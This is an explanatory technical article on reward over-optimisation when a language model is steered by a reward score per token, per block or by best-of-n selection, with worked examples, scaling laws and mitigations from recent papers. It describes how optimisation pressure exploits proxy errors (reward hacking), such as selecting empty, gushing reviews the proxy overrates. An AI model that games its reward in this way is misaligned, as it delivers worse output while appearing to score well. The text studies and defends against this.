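# Reward over-optimisation when a language model is steered per token, per block or by best-of-n selection

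## Steering a language model with an imperfect score

Reward over-optimisation is the decline in real quality that occurs when a system is optimised too strongly for an imperfect measure of quality. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It can occur when developers steer a language model's output with a separate score, such as an estimate of how much a reader would like the text, without changing the model itself. A little steering often improves the text, but with more steering the score can keep rising while the text gets worse. Developers can apply the score to every word, to short stretches of text or only to finished answers, and these procedures differ in how strongly they exploit the score's errors.

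A language model generates text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete response y, written p_base(y), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, where "base" refers to the base model, the frozen language model the developer wants to steer. The usual alternative to steering a frozen model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the score into the model's weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can swap one score for another without retraining.

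### What the scores measure

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which is higher for better responses. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked one as preferred. Training pushes σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) towards 1, where r is the score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

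In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) trained such a model on 112,000 examples from a public dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The model agreed with the workers on 74.58% of held-out pairs. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) reached 70.9% with a different model on test pairs from the same source. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human choices, and the rest is model error that a steering method can exploit.

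A sentiment classifier has a narrower task. It learns from labelled examples, such as film reviews, to estimate the probability that a text is positive. It may do this almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether a review is good, because it does not measure whether the review is informative or even grammatical.

A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attributes the flaws in learned scores to the compression of many-dimensional human standards into a single number. Very different texts can therefore get the same score, and much of the score ends up depending on surface traits that correlated with approval in the training data, such as length, an authoritative tone and tidy formatting. Strong optimisation makes this worse because it moves the output towards kinds of text that were rare in the scorer's training data.

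### Tokens, blocks and complete responses

A developer wants a base model to write positive film reviews. Given the prompt "Write a two-sentence review of the film", the model has so far produced "The film was". The developer has to choose a granularity, which is the length of text that one steering decision covers. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) divides the literature along similar lines, separating methods that rank finished responses from methods that guide each token or intermediate step.

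Token-level guidance changes the probability of each next token. Suppose the base model gives "slow" a probability of 0.5, "fine" 0.3 and "superb" 0.2, and a scorer rates the three resulting openings 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for positivity. Multiplying each probability by exp(2 × score) and rescaling so that they sum to one gives 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46. "Superb" is now the most likely word, and the method repeats this adjustment at each later token. Scoring these openings requires a prefix scorer, a model that predicts from an unfinished response the score the finished one will get.

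In block selection, the base model samples several short continuations without using the score. The software keeps the one with the best score and continues from there. Mudgal and colleagues also illustrate this with positive sentiment, using four candidate continuations of four tokens each. In best-of-n selection, the base model produces n complete reviews, the classifier scores each one, and the reader sees only the highest-scoring review. Here the classifier is at least scoring finished reviews, the kind of text it learned from.

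### Proxy score, gold score and over-optimisation

Experimenters cannot detect over-optimisation from the optimised score alone, so they use two scores. The proxy score is the imperfect reward, value or sentiment score that the method optimises. The gold score is the measure they take as the true goal, which may be a held-out reward model, a judge or the correctness of an answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave this arrangement its standard form in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Over-optimisation, which many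 papers call reward hacking, is the stretch past the gold score's peak, where further optimisation raises the proxy score but lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

Why should the gold score fall, instead of merely lagging behind? Suppose the proxy is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then a text with proxy score s has an expected gold score of

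s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the observed decline to the proxy becoming unreliable on outputs unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

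The true reward does not always decline. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the true reward falls although the proxy reward and the distance from the base model keep growing. They prove that, for a family of selection methods that includes best-of-n, the true reward has at most one turning point as the setting changes. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but this name overstates the result, because the true reward may rise throughout. The theorem also does not cover per-token guidance.

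### The common target

The "distance from the base model" needs a measure, and the usual one is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a steered distribution p it is

KL(p ‖ p_base) = the average of log p(y) − log p_base(y) over responses y drawn from p.

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when steering changes nothing, and it grows as the steered system favours responses that the base model would rarely produce. Gao and colleagues give a divergence of about 6 nats for best-of-1,000 and about 10 for best-of-60,000.

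Much of the theory starts from a trade between the two quantities: find the distribution with the highest average score, minus 1/λ times the KL divergence. This problem has one exact solution, the exponentially tilted distribution:

p(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(λ r(y))

Steering multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows with its score r(y), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. The guidance strength λ controls how quickly the factor grows. At λ = 0, every factor equals one and the distribution is the same as the base model's. As λ becomes very large, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response the base model can produce, however rare it was.

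Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, work through a case with two possible responses. Their example is about political slant, but the same numbers work for film reviews. Suppose the base model produces a lukewarm review, scored 1, with probability 0.9 and a warm review, scored 2, with probability 0.1. Their calculation uses λ = 1, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

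| λ | Probability of the warm review | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| 10 | more than 0.99 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The table doesn't show whether the warm review is better. A setting of λ = 10 is excellent if the score is right, but each row is worse than the one above it if the film was bad.

No one can sample directly from this distribution for real text. Khalaf and colleagues point out that drawing even one token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) gives the same reason for using best-of-n and a softer variant that picks one of the n samples at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be picked. Practical methods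 that work per token, per block or by best-of-n can therefore approximate the same tilted distribution with different errors.

### Over-steering

Over-optimisation and over-steering are different failures with similar names. In over-optimisation, the proxy score rises while the gold score falls. The film review might be two fluent, gushing sentences that would fit any film, with a classifier score of 0.99. In over-steering, the text degenerates so badly that even the proxy score falls. The review might then read "superb superb wonderful the superb", which the classifier may rate lower than a plain favourable sentence.

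Khanov and colleagues used token-level guidance, adding the reward model's score, times a weight w, to the base model's own score for each candidate token. They measured the average reward of the finished responses with the same reward model. The average rose with w up to a point and then declined, and at large w the responses also drifted from their prompts. The researchers suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward over the whole response.

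The tilted distribution supports a similar diagnosis. Under the exact target, the average proxy score cannot fall as λ grows, because its rate of change equals the variance of the score, which is never negative. A falling proxy score therefore points to error in approximating the target, for instance from choosing tokens one at a time by scores for unfinished text. Best-of-n with a fixed scorer does not have this problem, because the expected score of the best sample cannot fall as n grows.

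A developer can detect over-steering with the proxy alone, but needs a gold score to detect over-optimisation. Khanov and colleagues chose w = 1.5 for their main model because it gave the best average reward on validation data. Choosing w this way guards against over-steering but would not by itself reveal over-optimisation. However, they also used GPT-4 to compare steered responses with ordinary greedy output, and it rated the steered response at least as good in 64.33% of cases.

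### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment needs a gold score and a common scale of optimisation pressure to show whether tokens, blocks or complete responses over-optimise sooner. Many published comparisons have only one of these. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compares a blockwise method with best-of-30 at the same compute budget, on tasks that include positive film reviews, but its win rate counts how often a response has a greater reward than the base model's. This shows only which method finds high scores more efficiently. Analyses that relate reward to KL divergence have a similar gap. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) object that such results for best-of-n don't guarantee actual quality when the estimated and true rewards differ.

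The number of candidates is a poor scale for comparing best-of-n with block selection. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a new proof of this bound. Block selection repeats the selection at every block, so its bound is multiplied by the number of blocks. With six candidates, the bound is 0.96 nats per block and 2.88 for three blocks, close to the 2.93 for best-of-50. This is consistent with an experiment by Mudgal and colleagues, in which block selection with six candidates matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence when the reward was response length alone.

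Giving two methods the same guidance strength, λ, does not ensure that they are under the same pressure either. Tripling every score has exactly the same effect as tripling λ, so the pressure also depends on how the scores are scaled. A token-level λ also acts at every token, perhaps a hundred times in one response, while a λ for complete responses acts once.

The remaining measures are KL divergence and compute, and they can lead to different conclusions. Best-of-6 and block selection with six candidates use about the same compute to generate text, yet block selection can reach several times the KL divergence from the base model. Block selection could therefore over-optimise sooner at equal compute but not at equal divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar gains. They advise against using it to compare the amount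 of optimisation across methods, because a change unrelated to the score still adds divergence, while a well-aimed change that adds very little can alter behaviour a great deal. Their two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. They did not test token-level guidance or block selection.

The plots by Mudgal and colleagues may also favour token-level guidance, because they show best-of-n and block selection at their upper bounds on KL divergence, which may overstate how far those methods moved from the base model. The scorer can differ between levels too. On the human preference pairs, their prefix scorers agreed with people about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that scores complete responses. If a token-level method goes wrong earlier than best-of-n, the cause may be the weaker scorer rather than the granularity, unless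 the experiment also holds the scorer's accuracy fixed.

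## Choosing the best of n complete responses

Best-of-n selection samples n complete responses independently from the base model and returns the one that scores highest. The developer sets only n, which determines both the amount of computation and the strength of the optimisation.

### How n determines the pressure

The outcome depends only on how the proxy score ranks responses, so one can calculate the pressure without knowing the scores themselves. Let u be the share of the base model's output that scores below a given response. For one random response, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of n responses falls below a given u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability u^n. The density of the winner's u is therefore n · u^(n−1), and the KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of that density:

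log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the selected response. The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.93 for n = 1,024. At large n, doubling the number of samples adds about 0.7 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that this formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, the base model has two possible responses, which are equally likely. The true divergence is 0.46 nats at n = 4 and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when every possible response is improbable. At n = 1,000, for instance, the error is below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about 5 in a billion. That condition usually holds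 for answers of several sentences, but it fails for yes or no answers.

Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n's win rate against a fresh response from the base model, measured by the proxy score, is at most n/(n + 1). This bound is already 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16, so larger pools have little left to gain by this measure, while the divergence keeps growing.

### Why a larger pool selects overrated responses

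A response can win because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. A larger pool is more likely to contain an overrated response.

This alone makes the proxy score too high, but it need not lower the gold score. In the earlier case of independent, normally distributed errors, with both variances equal to one, the best of 4 responses has an average gold score of 0.73, and the proxy overestimates the gold score by an average of 0.73. For the best of 1,000, both figures are 2.29.

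The gold score falls when the proxy's errors are concentrated among the responses it scores highest. Suppose the film reviews are now scored on a ten-point scale. Of the base model's reviews, 89% are ordinary and 10% are good, and the proxy correctly scores these 5 and 8. The remaining 1% are gushing and empty, with a gold score of 2, but the proxy gives them 10.

| n | KL bound (nats) | Chance of returning an empty review | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
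|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 5.35 | 5.27 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 6.20 | 5.88 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 7.83 | 6.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% | 8.95 | 5.15 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | more than 99.9% | 10.00 | 2.00 |

The proxy is exactly right about 99% of reviews, yet best-of-64 is worse than a single random sample. High average accuracy is weak protection against over-optimisation because, when n is large, the selected review usually comes from the top of the proxy's ranking.

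Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which kinds of proxy error cause a decline. They plot the average gold score at each percentile of the proxy ranking and prove that best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if this curve turns down somewhere. When the gold score is bounded and errors are independent of quality, the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. With normal errors, the gold score keeps rising. With Laplace errors, which are large somewhat more often, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are comparatively frequent, a very high proxy score eventually carries no information about quality, and the average gold score returns to that of a random response. If errors depend on quality and the proxy is noisiest on bad responses, even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than random selection.

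Their test on public data suggests that an outright decline in accuracy is uncommon at moderate n. They tested each of 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the eighth of responses that the reward model ranked highest was less accurate than the average response, and all six involved code generation. One reward model improved the code at n = 2 and then lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, made the code worse as soon as n exceeded one. These results can't be extended to larger pools, because a fault confined to the top 0.1% of the ranking has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

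### The shape of the decline

Gao and colleagues had measured the decline much further out, with their large gold reward model and smaller proxies trained on its labels. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score for best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the base model and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The α term describes the initial improvement and the β term the growing damage. They settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted well. That is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

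Under the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The decline is therefore slow in terms of samples. If the gold score peaks at n = 64, increasing n to 1,024 reduces the gain by about 13%, and it takes roughly 890,000 samples to lose all of it. The score falls much faster in the film-review example because the errors there are extreme.

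Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies gave better gold scores. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A base model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which rises and falls more slowly with d than the best-of-n curve. Best-of-n searches close to the base model, so its divergence grows with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak. The lower KL divergence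 of best-of-n, noted earlier, is therefore not evidence that it is safer.

The choice of proxy can matter as much as the amount of optimisation pressure. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used best-of-n to compare several scores for summaries. One was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. As n grew, the quality of summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a lower level than that of summaries selected by learned reward models.

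### How much pressure the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their constants depended on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Responses have independent, normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of all responses suit any given prompt. The developer has M pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. The largest possible gain is then

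σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate limits. One limit is that a method that stays within K nats of the base model cannot gain more than σ√(2K), even with a perfect score. The other is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so the data cannot identify anything better than the best of those. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), the data contain no more information to guide optimisation. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL budget grow with log(pM).

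For best-of-n, where the divergence is about log n − 1, this would let n grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. That may be too generous, because the gain proved to be achievable depends on √M, while the upper limit depends on M. The theory also shows when more optimisation pressure stops helping, but it does not derive a decline beyond that point. Any harm there depends on how the particular proxy fails.

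The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's highest average gold score, over values of n up to 8,192, grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, log M explained 99.0% and √M explained 80.3%, so the exact form is uncertain. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies. Increasing M 500-fold, the full range of the experiment, multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

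The fits concern the height of the peak and do not test whether it moves to larger n at the recommended rate, so support for the budget rule still comes mostly from the simplified model.

### Stopping in time, or selecting more softly

A developer with some gold scores can look for the peak, or hacking threshold, directly. Khalaf and colleagues derive that its existence depends on how the gold score changes at the two ends of the proxy ranking. If the gold score rises with rank at the bottom and falls at the top, best-of-n first helps and then hurts. If it rises at both ends, more samples continue to help in the long run.

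Their theorem that the average turns at most once for any bounded gold score appears too broad. Suppose the proxy's lowest-ranked 30% of answers are wrong, the next 60% right, the next 9.99% wrong and the top 0.01% right. Best-of-n is correct 60% of the time at n = 1, 72% at n = 2, 12% at n = 20 and almost always at n = 100,000, so accuracy turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than the gold score has along the proxy ranking, which allows for this case.

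HedgeTune, the tuning procedure that Khalaf and colleagues propose, needs a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, calculates how the average gold score changes with the setting, and finds the setting where that change is zero. It does not need the base model's probabilities. If the average gold score has more than one turning point, HedgeTune could choose a poor setting.

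The procedure can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n candidates at random with

probability of candidate i = exp(λ rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ rⱼ),

where rᵢ is the candidate's proxy score. At λ = 0 the choice is uniform and the output is the same as the base model's. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. A moderate λ prevents one overrated candidate from winning every time, so the developer can use a large pool without applying the full pressure.

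How well this works depends on the scale of the scores. In the film-review example with a very large pool, the best λ for the raw scores gives an average gold score of 5.72. This avoids the collapse to 2.00 but is well below the 6.64 from ordinary best-of-16. Any λ large enough to favour the good reviews, scored 8, favours the empty ones, scored 10, even more. Replacing the raw scores with percentiles brings the good and empty reviews much closer together, and the best λ then gives 6.60.

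A third option, Best-of-Poisson, runs best-of-n with a random number of samples, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. For percentile scores, the result is almost identical to the exponentially tilted distribution described earlier. At equal average proxy score, their KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats. This gives developers a practical way to approximate that distribution by setting only μ. The gold score still falls if μ is too large, so Best-of-Poisson does not by itself prevent over-optimisation.

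Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy that matched the gold score except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it only for the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection gave a gold score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. This set-up matches the theory by construction. They then trained small proxies, with 44 million parameters, on labels from a separate gold reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Where over-optimisation occurred, a well-chosen λ kept the gold score at its peak as n grew. Where the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

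Soft selection has not clearly beaten a simple cap on n. Gui and colleagues chose a cap using half of their data and tested it on the other half, alongside a rank-based soft rule. In the six problematic code combinations, both raised accuracy by about 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the gains were below one point. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) also reports only a modest benefit from soft selection in robot control.

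### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Tuning n leaves the conflict between its two roles in place: a small pool may contain no excellent response, while a large one probably contains an overrated one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* describes this conflict with a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good alternative policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

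C/n + ε√n.

C is larger when the base model rarely produces the kind of response the alternative policy gives, and ε² is the proxy's average squared error on the base model's output. The second term grows with n because the proxy's large errors can be concentrated in rare responses. A proxy with average squared error ε² may be wrong by ε√n on one response in every n, and a pool of n samples contains at least one such response about 63% of the time. With scores between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is useless by n = 100. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss grows at this rate, but these are worst cases and many proxies will do better.

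Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential weight in the tilted distribution with a straight line:

p(y) = p_base(y) · max(0, r(y) − t)/γ.

The developer sets γ, with larger values being more cautious, and the software calculates the cut-off t so that the probabilities sum to one. It first samples n responses to estimate t. It then goes through a second set of responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. Responses below the cut-off are never accepted.

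The straight line limits the weight of an extreme score. In the film-review example, γ = 0.35 puts the cut-off at 5. An empty review then gets 5/3 the weight of a good one, and since good reviews are ten times as common, the method returns a good review 86% of the time. The average gold score is 7.14, higher than best-of-n achieves at any n. Best-of-n could score higher with a different mix of reviews, but for a fixed γ the method guarantees a minimum gold score that does not drop as n grows. The actual score may still decline from an early high. Choosing the ideal γ requires ε and C, which developers usually do not know.

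On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it restrains every move away from the base model's usual output, including moves towards unusual responses that are better. They add that it rarely beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Their objection carries some weight because Block is an author of both papers.

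Their own method, which they call caution, lowers the scores of individual responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the base model, which requires prompts but no human labels. The network makes larger errors on responses unlike those it learned from. For each candidate the software calculates

adjusted score = proxy score − w × prediction error,

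where w is a chosen weight, and returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

Yu and colleagues trained the network on GSM8K problems and tested it on other GSM8K problems, on the harder maths set MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The base model was the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Each entry below gives the highest accuracy in per cent at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

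| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Proxy score with caution | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution nearly removes the decline. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement with n as monotonic, though the table shows a fall of 1.5 points after the peak. They also report a 15.5% gain, but this is a relative figure that compares caution at its best n with ordinary best-of-n at n = 512. When both use n = 512, the difference is 9.6 percentage points.

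In the last row, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model's score did almost as well as the full method on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. This result is harder to explain as a correction to a useful proxy. On one problem in the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first among 1,000 candidates, and adding the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer that followed the format from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from following the format. If so, caution would be less useful for open-ended writing, where the best response may be unusual.

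The GSM8K decline is also not universal. Gui and colleagues found no statistically clear fall on the same benchmark with four other reward models, up to n = 256. Their base model had 7 billion parameters, and their reward models included ones with 4 and 8 billion. By contrast, two of the three reward models that Yu and colleagues plotted had about 1 billion or fewer. Better reward models may have moved the peak beyond n = 256.

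## Adjusting the probability of each token

Unlike best-of-n selection, token-level guidance can steer a response from the first word, but each adjustment relies on an estimate of how the unfinished response will turn out.

### One decoding step

Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and let sz be the same text with a candidate token z added. The base model gives z a probability p_base(z), and the scorer gives it a value V(z), which estimates how good the finished response will be if z comes next. The software then samples the next token from

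p(z) ∝ p_base(z) · exp(λV(z)),

where λ is the guidance strength. To save time, it often scores only the ten or so tokens that the base model considers most likely. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so only the differences between candidates matter.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that, at a single step, this distribution maximises λ times the expected rise in V, minus the KL divergence from the base model's next-token distribution.

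The table returns to the review that begins "The film was", with the same three candidates and scores as before.

| Next token | Base probability | Score | Probability at λ = 2 | Probability at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.23 | less than 0.01 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| superb | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

Now suppose an accurate scorer would have given "superb" only 0.6, so the score is too high by e = 0.3. This error multiplies the weight of "superb" by exp(λe) and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the odds of "superb" against all the other tokens combined grow by the same factor, which is about 1.8 at λ = 2 and 11 at λ = 8. With the accurate score, "superb" would have had a probability of 0.32 at λ = 2 and 0.58 at λ = 8.

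Such errors are also more likely to affect a long response, because each step is another chance to pick an overrated token. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, an overrated token would have a probability of 1% if the scores were accurate. An error that multiplies its odds by 11 raises this to 10%, and the chance of picking at least one such token in 20 steps rises from 18% to 88%. The base model then continues from whichever token the software picked.

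### Where the score comes from

The simplest source of V(z) is an ordinary reward model. ARGS (Khanov and colleagues) uses the model's score for the unfinished text sz as V(z). This needs no further training, but the reward model has to run once per candidate token, and it was trained only on complete responses.

The usual training target for a prefix scorer is the expected reward, meaning the average score of the finished responses if the base model continues from that point without guidance. Mudgal and colleagues compare two ways to train one. FUDGE, a method that Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, takes a complete response y with reward r(y) and minimises

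½ Σ (V(s) − r(y))²,

where the sum runs over every prefix s of y. A good opening gets a low target whenever the response happens to end badly, but over many responses the squared error pushes V(s) towards the average. For this to be the right average, the training responses must come from the base model.

Their own variant, CD-Q, replaces the target r(y) with the scorer's average value one token later:

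½ Σ (V(s) − v(s))², where v(s) = Σ p_base(z) V(sz).

At the end of the response, v(s) is the actual reward, so information about the reward passes back one token at a time to the beginning. CD-Q can learn from responses that the base model did not write, but it still needs that model's next-token probabilities. FUDGE's targets are noisy because each reflects a single ending. CD-Q's targets are less noisy but contain the scorer's own errors.

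Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the token scores into the reward model. Their autoregressive reward model has the architecture of a language model and outputs a probability q(z) for each possible next token. The reward of a complete response is the sum of log q over its tokens. Training minimises

−log σ(b · [Σ log q(preferred) − Σ log q(rejected)]),

where the sums run over the tokens of the two responses in a preference pair and b is a constant. When the software generates text, V(z) is simply log q(z), so it samples from p_base(z) · q(z)^λ after rescaling. One pass through the reward model scores the whole vocabulary.

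Xu and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality. Subtracting log Σ exp(r) from any reward r turns it into a log-probability and preserves every comparison between responses to the same prompt. However, the proof covers only scores for complete responses. The sampling rule generally produces a different distribution from the sequence-level target, because it rescales the probabilities at every token rather than once for the whole response.

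A developer can also obtain token scores from two existing language models, one tuned on human preferences and the other its untuned original:

V(z) = log p_tuned(z) − log p_untuned(z).

Emulated fine-tuning, by Mitchell and colleagues, steers a larger base model using a small tuned model and its untuned version. If the untuned model is also the base model being steered, λ = 1 reproduces the tuned model exactly, and any higher λ amplifies the changes from tuning.

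Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain why this ratio can serve as a token score. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For an ideally tuned model,

β · V(z) = reward for z + value of sz − value of s,

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the untuned model and "value" includes the reward still to come. A token therefore scores well if it improves the prospects of the response. In one illustration, they altered a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The tuned model's ratios picked out the altered words and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples. The formula also describes the pair's own continuations, which may differ from those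 of a larger base model.

### Applying a full-response reward model to unfinished text

The first of these sources, the ordinary reward model, is trained on complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, argue that this training places no constraint on the scores of prefixes. If each token contributes part of the final reward, the training data determine the total but not how it is divided among the tokens. A reward model could fit the preference data perfectly while giving every prefix a score of zero and assigning the whole reward at the last token. Guidance from that model could change only the last token.

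This shows what training permits, but an actual network may still score prefixes sensibly. Rashid and colleagues tested this with 40 pairs of summaries. They cut a quarter of the pairs to 25% of their length, a quarter to 50% and a quarter to 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people then chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model matched their choices on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is no better than chance. This is weak evidence because there were at most ten pairs per length, and people may also find fragments hard to judge.

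Their remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes. It cuts both responses in a preference pair to the same number of tokens and assumes that the preferred response has the better prefix. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response starting with one prefix is preferred to a response starting with the other.

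PARGS still does not sample from the sequence-level target. For prefixes of i tokens, let π_i be the exponentially tilted distribution

π_i(sz) ∝ p_base(sz) · exp(λr(sz)).

This is the distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would aim for if every response stopped after i tokens. The decoding rule gives z a weight of p_base(z) · exp(λr(sz)). Dividing by exp(λr(s)) makes no difference, because that number is the same for every candidate, and p_base(z) equals p_base(sz)/p_base(s). Hence

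p(z) ∝ π_i(sz) / π_(i−1)(s).

If summing π_i over its last token gave π_(i−1), the ratio would be an ordinary conditional probability from one distribution. In general, the sum also contains a factor that varies with s, so the numerator and denominator belong to two different RLHF policies, and no single RLHF policy governs the whole response. Rashid and colleagues accept this to get a practical method, since exact sampling is infeasible for real text. Their derivation does not depend on how the scorer was trained, so it also applies to ARGS.

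The comparison covered summaries of Reddit posts, dialogue, and general instructions. The base models were GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 7B, and Zephyr 7B. Each entry is the average reward over 100 prompts, measured with a full-response reward model rather than the one PARGS used for guidance.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
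| Prefix scorer trained with FUDGE | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

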